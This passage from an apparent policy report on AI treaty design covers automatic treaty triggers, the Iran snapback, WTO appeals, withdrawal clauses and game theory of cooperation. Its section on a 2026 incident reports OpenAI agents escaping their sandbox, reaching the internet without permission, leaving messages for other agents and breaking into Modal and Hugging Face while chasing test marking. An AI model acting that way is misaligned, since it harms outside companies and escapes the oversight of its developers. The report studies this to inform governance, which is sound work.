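A single project's mistakes would also be more likely to go unnoticed, because no other laboratory would be doing similar work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. But more sites and nationalities would make secrets harder to keep. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, an enrichment company with British, Dutch and German owners. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

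The two proposals differ most on speed. MAGIC's researchers would start with existing abilities and stop whenever they could not prove that the next step was safe. Forethought's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes the project would then be far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments.

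That lead would help only if the members used it to slow down. The draft treaty leaves the safety policy for later and requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt it. The United States could therefore block strict conditions for a pause after the other members had helped pay for faster development.

The author has since become more hesitant about the idea. In the newsletter version, they give more weight to the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research less than expected, and that companies will have commercial reasons to make their systems safe. If so, the world would have less need for a project that could pause, and less reason to accept the concentration of power that comes with it.

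## Rules that take effect without a vote

Whether a treaty relies on a council, inspectors or a joint project, someone eventually has to act against the United States or China, and many governments would rather not. An automatic trigger is meant to spare them that decision by fixing the penalty in advance.

### Four places where discretion can return

A trigger has four parts: an event, someone who certifies that it has happened, a consequence, and someone who can stop the consequence. Suppose an AI treaty provides that if a party keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours, the other parties stop selling it AI chips. A leading power could escape through any of the four parts:

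- **Event:** it claims that the inspectors are only waiting for security clearance, so it has not refused them.
- **Certifier:** it presses the Director-General not to certify a refusal, or keeps the post vacant.
- **Consequence:** it persuades an ally to go on granting export licences.
- **Power to stop:** it wins a council vote to waive the penalty.

States have already tried rules of this kind for sanctions, trade disputes and nuclear tests.

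| | Event | Who certifies it | Consequence | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | A serious breach of the 2015 nuclear deal | Any state in the deal, by letter | UN sanctions return after 30 days | Nine Security Council members, if no permanent member vetoes |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling | A breach of trade rules | A panel of experts, then an appeals body | The ruling binds the loser | All members together, including the winner |
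| Test-ban treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | The UN Secretary-General, who receives the documents | The treaty takes effect 180 days later | Any of the 44, by not ratifying |

### How the Iran sanctions came back

Under the 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Iran limited its nuclear work in return for an end to UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions but made them easy to restore. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes the procedure for restoring them.

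Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt one, the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Normally Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore sanctions. But here the resolution was to keep them lifted, so a Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped to bring them back.

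The United States tried the procedure first. It had left the deal in 2018, but it argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it still had the right to start the snapback. Most Council members disagreed, because the resolution gave that right to a "participant State". The Council took no action. The attempt failed because other governments did not accept the United States as the certifier, and they carried on as if the sanctions had not returned.

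France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, and they had a strong factual case. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), the IAEA found Iran had exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium by nearly 50 times. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, eleven weeks after the IAEA's Board had found Iran in noncompliance.

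On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, and only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension. On 26 September the same four members voted for it and nine voted against (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*). Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so no Western member had to veto either. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, or midnight GMT (Reuters, 2025, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*).

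Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had never properly completed its procedure for settling disputes, so their letter was void. They also said that all of Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had followed the resolution "to the letter".

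The text favours the Europeans, since it requires only a notification from a participating state that believes there has been a serious breach, not the agreement of other members. But Russia and China could weaken the sanctions without winning the legal argument, by refusing to help enforce them.

### The vetoes that snapback left in place

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). A Council committee is supposed to supervise the sanctions with the help of a panel of experts. The trigger formally restored the committee and the panel, but neither could start work without further decisions.

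The committee still had no chair in March 2026, so the United States, as Council president that month, tried to deliver the committee's regular report. But the committee approves its reports by consensus, and Russia and China objected, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

In April the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and Russia and China rejected all of them, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). The panel had therefore never had any members when the two countries vetoed its extension in September.

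The United Kingdom maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. According to a VOA editorial, the US government accuses Russia of breaking them, including by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. France has spoken of finding other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024.

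An AI treaty could avoid some of this by appointing its monitors before any dispute and keeping them in office until the council agreed on replacements. Letting chip licences expire would not require a committee.

The snapback voting rule itself would be worth copying. Suppose China accuses the United States before MIRI's fifteen-member council, and every member takes part. Under the September draft, China needs eight votes for a penalty, so an abstention helps the United States. An abstention would help China under a snapback rule, because the penalty would follow unless eight members voted to stop it. This could matter a great deal if many governments on the council were afraid to take sides.

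But under Resolution 2231 the accuser also certifies the breach. If an AI treaty copied this rule, China could put American chip supplies at risk by saying it believed the United States had broken the treaty, and the United States could do the same to China. A safer rule would let any party ask for certification but leave the decision to inspectors, who could confirm a simple fact such as a locked door.

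### The WTO's empty appeals body

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders replaced this veto with reverse consensus, under which a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member present objects, and the winner has no reason to object. The same rule applies when the winner asks permission to retaliate with tariffs.

WTO rulings bound both of today's leading AI powers, the United States and China. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union had prepared retaliation against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and it dropped its export quotas in January 2015.

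But the founders kept the old rule of ordinary consensus for appointing judges to the seven-seat Appellate Body, so any member can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing deadlines. From 2017 it blocked every appointment, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear an appeal.

A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending as long as the appeals body has too few judges to hear it. In September 2020 a panel ruled for China in a case about President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed the next month, and the ruling has had no legal effect. The United States did not have to persuade any other member to reject the ruling, because it had already stopped the appeals body from working.

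Other governments that lost cases have escaped in the same way. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute process for appeals among themselves, but it does not bind the United States, which did not join.

A few words in the original agreement could have prevented this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrived, or by making a panel's ruling final if no one was available to hear an appeal. An AI treaty would need similar defaults for its inspectors, its Director-General and any court.

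### The test ban's 44 vetoes

Under Article XIV, the test-ban treaty takes effect only after 44 listed states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. This condition requires no interpretation, so nobody can dispute whether it has been met. Thirty-five of the states have ratified, down from 36 before Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has signed but withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Even if the United States ratified, any one of the other eight could still keep the treaty out of force. States that have ratified may meet to discuss how to speed up the process, but they cannot remove a state from the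 required list or use the treaty's on-site inspections until it is in force.

The negotiators made the list because a test ban without the states most likely to test would have been weak. An AI treaty that named the United States and China would face the same trade-off. Replacing the names with a share of the world's computing power would not help much, because the United States holds most of that power.

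### A pause when safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable

The best-known AI proposal with a trigger is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out its terms. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits during development. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set this threshold and help carry out the audits. If they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

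The proposal covers military as well as civilian models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. It would require the United States and China to join. These terms leave a leading power less room to avoid the rules than many of the alternatives do.

The certifier is the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues do not say who would appoint the institutes, so presumably each government would keep appointing its own. A government could then replace a director who was about to order a pause, or change the institute's purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

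The proposal also gives conflicting answers about what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. According to one sentence, the institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a single doubtful institute could delay the model. But the next sentence provides for a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that a single confident institute could allow it to proceed.

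In a hypothetical case, the American, British and Chinese institutes judge American models. Each institute wrongly flags one in ten safe models as dangerous and misses one in five dangerous models, and their errors are independent.

| Institutes needed for a pause | Safe models paused | Dangerous models missed | Dangerous models missed if the American institute always approves |
|---|---|---|---|
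| One of three | 27% | 1% | 4% |
| Two of three | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% | 100% |

Requiring two of the three institutes to agree looks like the best compromise if every institute is honest. If the American institute approves every American model, the rule misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. If the Chinese institute also condemns every American model, the British institute decides every case alone. A better panel would exclude the institutes of the developer's own government and that government's main rival, but the remaining institutes would need access to the model. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own country. The other institutes would then have to trust the home institute's test results.

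A pause would also depend on the government of the country where the developer worked. The proposal's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause" development, but its detailed terms make states responsible for enforcing the pause. If Washington ignored a pause, the proposal would impose no automatic penalty. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* wrote that dominant states have often refused to give up their advantages, citing climate policy. The proposal does little to address this, since it relies on the same states to restrain themselves.

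### What should set off an AI trigger?

Treaty drafters could choose a simpler trigger than a judgement about risk. The main candidates are the size of a training run, the results of a test and a serious incident.

| Event | Clarity | Ease of manipulation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training size | High, once the parties agree on what to count | Developers can split a run or move work into later stages | Many, because harmless large models cross the line too |
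| Test results | Low, because small changes to a test can change the result | Developers can choose easy tests, and a model may hide its abilities | Some, because doing well on a test does not prove that a model can cause harm |
| Serious incident | Depends on how the treaty defines harm | Companies can report late, and a rival could stage an incident | Few if it requires great harm, but then it fires too late |

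Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation used after the main training run. The threshold would need frequent changes as training methods improve, and some researchers recommend reviewing it every couple of months. Each review would be a new political decision, which an automatic trigger is supposed to avoid.

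Tests come closer to measuring danger, but rewording a question can significantly change a model's score. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests tests whose results would be hard to dismiss, such as a trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take longer than a multiple-choice test.

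Other researchers would require developers to prove that a model is safe, so any gap in the evidence would keep the model paused. This would make it harder for a leading power to avoid a pause by withholding information. But nobody can yet supply that kind of proof for an advanced model, so the rule would amount to a ban.

An incident trigger has the advantage that something has visibly gone wrong by the time the rule takes effect. Its main problem is deciding how serious the incident must be, a question California faced in the summer of 2026.

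### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to work out when different triggers would have fired before or during the July attack by the company's agents. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents on an internal system |
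| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application on Modal, another company's platform |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
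| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A trigger at 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have fired before any of this, since OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to its leading product, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's declaration or records from its chips would have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. But the same trigger would have fired for dozens of models that had not attacked anyone, so it would have given a government no particular reason to worry about this one.

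A trigger based on test scores could have missed the danger because, according to OpenAI, the agents' intrusion did not improve the score. The agents were trying to pass a test in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many were trying to satisfy stricter marking than OpenAI was using. An institute would have had to study the agents' actions as well as their results.

When an incident trigger fires depends on how it is defined. If unauthorised internet access had been enough, the trigger would have fired on 26 May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The first break-in at another company happened on 9 July, but nobody could have certified an attack by OpenAI's agents before 20 July, when OpenAI made the link from its own records. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped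 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The attack did not trigger California's incident law, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The incident must involve death, injury or similarly grave harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

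Even a broader law would have left the company some discretion over when it had "discovered" the problem. If the deadline ran from the late-May observation, a report would have been due around mid-June, in time to prevent the break-in. If it ran from the June alert, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day too late. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

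The planned incident channel between the United States and China has the same definition problem. VOA reports that Triolo thinks a notification would be likely if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown, and the attack would probably not meet that standard.

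Most of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. It brought in the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research but restricted what they could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only events from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May. A foreign government that wanted to invoke a treaty would have had to rely on OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face could show from its own servers.

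A treaty could close part of this gap by sending serious security alerts to outside inspectors at the same time as the developer's staff. On 27 June, inspectors would then have shared the decision with staff whose employer wanted the test to continue. The immediate consequence should be mild, such as stopping the affected test for a few days while inspectors read the records. A false alarm would then do little harm, and staff would have less reason to play down a real one. If inspectors confirmed that a model had broken into another company, the treaty could require a longer suspension of that model. The treaty would also have to say when each suspension ends, because the decision to lift it could otherwise become another way to avoid the rules.

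An incident trigger could be of some use even if the United States refused to join. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, so a victim abroad can sometimes detect an attack without American inspectors. The parties could agree that a confirmed attack on any of them would automatically suspend the developer's access to their markets. They could not stop the model from running in an American data centre, and they might struggle to prove whose agent it was if the developer withheld its records.

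## Game theory of joining, obeying and leaving

Even an automatic penalty applies only to a treaty's current members, so states need a reason to join and to stay. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out the theory for pollution and concluded that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

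### Ten identical states

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version simple enough to work by hand. Each state decides whether to restrain some harmful activity. Restraint lowers that state's payoff by *c* and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by *d*. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *dk* − *c* and each of the others gets *dk*.

Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself loses *c* = 1 but gains *d* = 0.4 for every state that restrains itself, including itself. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 0.6. Two states acting together lose 0.2 each (0.8 − 1), so they would do better to give up restraint. Three gain 0.2 each (1.2 − 1). A group of *k* states gains by cooperating only if *dk* > *c*, or *k* > *c*/*d*. Here *c*/*d* is 2.5, so the smallest group that gains has three members.

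That group is also stable. If one member leaves, the other two lose by carrying on, so they stop, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.2. If a fourth state joins, its payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so it stays out.

The seven outsiders get six times as much as the members, so every state would prefer to stay out, provided three others act. Barrett shows that if the states choose in turn, the first seven refuse and the last three have to join. A powerful state that expects others to act anyway therefore has a reason to refuse early and in public.

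If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 3. A treaty might include a rule that everyone abandons restraint if anyone leaves, but the threat is not credible. Once one state had left, the other nine would get 2.6 each by continuing to restrain themselves and nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would agree to ignore it. In this example, the limit is still three states even if they face the same choice every year and can punish one another later.

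| Benefit to every state when one restrains itself | Stable members, out of ten | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain with the stable membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

A treaty attracts every state only when there is very little to gain from it. When the benefit is large, two or three states have enough reason to act without the others, so the others can leave the work to them.

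Barrett reached this result even after assuming that states always obey the treaties they sign. The worst thing a member can do is behave like an outsider, so a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter them from cheating. But in the model everyone can see what everyone else is doing, and the members of an AI treaty could not count on that. A state that trained a forbidden AI model in secret would keep the benefit of its rivals' restraint, whereas one that left openly would probably lose it. A state could therefore gain from cheating even when it would not gain from leaving.

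### A state that is larger, or expects to win

Suppose that one of the ten states is a leading power whose developers cause far more of the danger. It loses 5 by restraining them, and every state, including itself, gains 2. Joining therefore leaves it 3 worse off, whichever other states are members. The state whose membership would reduce the danger most has the least to gain from joining.

Size can also favor restraint. If the leading power valued its own restraint at 6, it would stop without a treaty. An American government would be in that position if it were convinced that American models were the main danger to Americans.

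The prospect of winning a race works against this. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to hold back. The first to leave improves its chance of winning, but both lose the safety the agreement gave them. Suppose leaving first raises a bloc's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The bloc gains by leaving if it values victory more than half as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If its rival notices at once and starts racing too, the head start might add only 2 points to its chance of winning. It would then gain by leaving only if it valued victory more than two and a half times as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

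The leading state is harder to satisfy because it gives up more by stopping. If the United States thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning and China a 20 per cent chance, it would give up four times as much as China by stopping, while both would avoid the same catastrophe.

Some writers think that racing is a mistake even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two states 5 points each if neither races, but gives a state that races alone only 3, because rushing endangers the state that does it. With those payoffs, neither state would leave a working agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

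The points reflect a judgement about risk, however, which governments may not share. If victory were worth 10 and a catastrophe 0, racing alone would be worth more than 5 whenever the chance of catastrophe was below one half. A treaty between the two powers might depend less on its clauses than on whether both governments think that chance is high enough to deter them from racing.

### When one defector can cause the whole harm

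A pollution treaty helps even if only half the world joins, because any cut in emissions reduces the damage. But a superintelligence that escaped control would harm everyone, no matter how many states had held back from building one. Lesser dangers from AI are more like pollution, since every developer that secures its agents reduces the number of break-ins.

In a variant of the ten-state example, restraint still lowers a state's payoff by 1, but each state gets 4 if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise. A state that leaves gains 1 and loses 4, so a treaty with all ten members is stable. Having no treaty is also stable, because a state that expects even one other not to hold back would lose 1 by restraining itself and gain nothing. The problem is now that each state needs to be sure of the others, rather than that states free-ride, and a single government that does not believe in the danger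 can deprive the rest of the benefit.

In practice, a country outside the treaty would need time to build the dangerous system, so even a partial treaty would delay it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would cause a delay of about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They added that the delay could be longer, because it was unclear how long anyone would need to get from the frontier to superintelligence.

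Newer estimates of the American lead over China differ. Finke cites a 2026 figure of around seven months, close to the earlier estimate of six. The newsletter post *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down unilaterally. If the claim is right, six months understates the lead.

Neither figure quite measures what treaty designers need to know. A seven-month lead means that Chinese models match American ones seven months later while both countries are working at full speed. Chinese developers might take longer if they had no new American models to learn from, or less time if American researchers moved abroad.

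On the 2025 figures, China's signature would add about a year and a half to an American pause, while a hundred signatures from states without large data centres would add almost nothing. An AI treaty's value therefore depends less on the number of ratifications than on how far behind the nearest outsider is, and whether the members can use the time to make AI safer or to bring that outsider in.

### Thresholds, penalties and payments

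A participation threshold suits a problem in which every important state has to hold back. The United States could ratify knowing it would have no obligations until China ratified too. But a threshold reassures only a state that already wants the treaty. A power that prefers to race can use it as a veto, as has happened with the test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 specific states. Barrett notes that most treaties attract more parties than their thresholds require, which suggests that thresholds mainly help willing states move together.

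Penalties on outsiders can make an unwilling state want to join. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, say $25 a ton, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff doesn't depend on how much pollution went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

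In the first ten-state example, joining leaves an outsider 0.6 worse off, so any penalty above 0.6 would bring in all seven outsiders. The leading power in the second example would join only if the penalty were above 3. Nordhaus found much the same pattern in his economic model. Without penalties, only groups that cut emissions very little were stable. A fairly low penalty tariff attracted many members as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton. Clubs that require more of their members need larger penalties for outsiders.

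One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that this is difficult because a large penalty usually hurts the states that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. In his view, the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible mainly because members wanted it anyway, to stop production of ozone-destroying chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty.

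An embargo on AI chips would have the same advantage. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from non-parties. Members would have good reason to do this even if it persuaded nobody, because each chip withheld would slow a possible defector. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest ending that too if necessary.

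This could be decisive against most countries, but it is much weaker against the two that matter most, since American companies design the leading chips and China makes some of its own. The members could add general tariffs, but a trade war with either economy would hurt them badly. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

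Payments look more promising in the second example, but each payer has a reason to let the others pay. Three states would each gain 2 from the leading power's restraint, so they could pay it 1 each to cover its loss and still be better off. If one of them stopped paying, the other two would still gain by paying 1.5 each, and the one that stopped would get the benefit for free. Barrett concludes that payments on their own do almost nothing to make a treaty enforceable. In the ozone treaty, they helped bring in poorer countries and made the trade ban look fair, but the rich countries then needed a reason to keep paying.

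Nobody is likely to have enough money to pay the United States or China to restrain itself, but each can offer the other its own restraint in return. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation if both gain from it and each can see what the other does. If one leaves, the other loses nothing by ending its own restraint too, so its threat to do so is credible. This supports starting with an agreement between the two powers and using chips to attract or restrain everyone else, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues propose. The argument doesn't apply if one of the two would rather race.

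Negotiators can also win members by asking for less. Barrett points out that free-riding may then be hard to see, because every country has joined but promised too little. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Forethought's charter requires approval, would be easier for the leading powers to accept than MIRI's 10^24, because it would let them build much more capable models.

### Leaving MIRI's treaty

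Article XV of the November draft lets a party withdraw for the same "extraordinary events" as the NPT, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or place them under the control of the treaty's council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country left to race, others would follow.

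The duty would work for a government that wanted to leave because inspections were expensive or unpopular, but probably not for a leading power that wanted to leave to build superintelligence, because that power would first have to give up the equipment it needed. It would more likely keep the chips and defy the treaty. Even then, the other states would have been warned, and the departing state would still be legally required to let inspectors in until the year was over.

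Article XII allows the use of force, under the name "Protective Actions", against any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the acting state should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that complies with the article or treat it as aggression.

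A state that has left the treaty has made no such promise, and the parties cannot make it on its behalf. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and they think self-defence may require striking first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would count training a model as one. Article 103 also gives the Charter's rules priority over any other treaty, so the parties could not make an unlawful strike lawful by agreeing to it among themselves.

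The threat is also much more believable against some states than others. The draft's examples include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a government would risk that only if it was nearly certain the alternative was worse. Although Article XII applies to every state, the United States and China could use it against others far more safely than anyone could use it against them.

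### When the limits should end

A state may also want to leave because the treaty has achieved its goal, or because nobody can tell when it will. Finke looked at eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly covered states that wanted to leave before the goal was reached.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training computation, and asks when they should raise the limit. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers could spend the wait preparing to race the day after. A long period without serious AI incidents would be some evidence of safety, but a state that wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments would be handing it a decision they care about a great deal.

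He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This would appeal to a government that feared being tied down forever. It would also give each leading power an easy way out in the fifth year, because the treaty apparently ends unless the parties agree to extend it.

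Before then, a party could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. If the parties needed longer than that to leave, the outsider might catch up while they were still bound. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

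Finke proposes four months' notice so that members can react to an outsider, while MIRI proposes 12 months so that they have time to react to a member that leaves. A treaty could do both by setting a long notice period and letting a majority shorten it for everyone if inspectors or intelligence services showed that an outsider was catching up.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected were linked to undeclared plutonium, the government gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

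In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier. Many governments replied that a state cannot save a partly served notice period for later, and that North Korea would have to start again. They also disputed whether its complaints, about American hostility and an IAEA resolution, were extraordinary events that justified withdrawal. Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States regards North Korea as a party in breach.

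The argument about the notice soon made little difference. A new three-month notice period would have ended in April 2003, and North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006. Talks and pressure failed to stop it in the more than three years between, and the sanctions that followed the test did not make it give up its weapons. The case shows that a dispute over withdrawal matters little if the state keeps the equipment. A leading AI power would be much harder to punish than North Korea, which was a small, poor country.

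### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

Governments join more readily if they know they can leave. Nobody can say how dangerous AI will be in five years or who will be ahead, so governments will hesitate to sign a permanent treaty. Finke adds that a state is more likely to cheat on a treaty that leaves it too little freedom. Rivals are better off if a state openly leaves than if it stays and hides a data centre.

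The argument against letting states withdraw freely is that a promise means little if the state that made it can cancel it. Barrett points out that a country is legally bound only by treaties it belongs to, so its compliance record is irrelevant if nothing deters it from leaving. The other parties would also prepare for its departure by keeping their research teams together and their chips ready, and all of them could be racing again within weeks.

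Both arguments are sound, but a state that leaves a treaty also has to build what it needs to race. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major navies' largest warships and was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on that date. It was then free to build larger battleships, but the first, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until December 1941.

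An AI data centre takes only months to build, so a treaty would have to create a delay between a country's withdrawal and any advantage it gained by leaving. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no party could stockpile them and then leave. They would restrict trade in chipmaking machines more tightly than trade in chips, even between members, because a country might join, build factories with imported equipment and then withdraw. Controls like these would make a short notice period less dangerous, because a leading power could keep its legal right to leave while its rivals would have time to respond. But the controls would have to cover American chip designers and China's growing chip industry, and both governments would give up the means of leaving quickly for as long as they stayed in the treaty.

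## Statistics, surveys and exercises on treaty design

Barrett's models show which treaties would hold together if governments weighed gains and losses as he assumes. Other researchers have compared large numbers of real treaties to see which features are associated with success. Treaties with penalties tended to do better, but very few of the treaties studied restrained a leading power against its will.

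### Penalties and results

The broadest comparison is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). Hoffman describes the ten-year project in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

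The studies measured different things, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 and an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 both have a Z-statistic of 2. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

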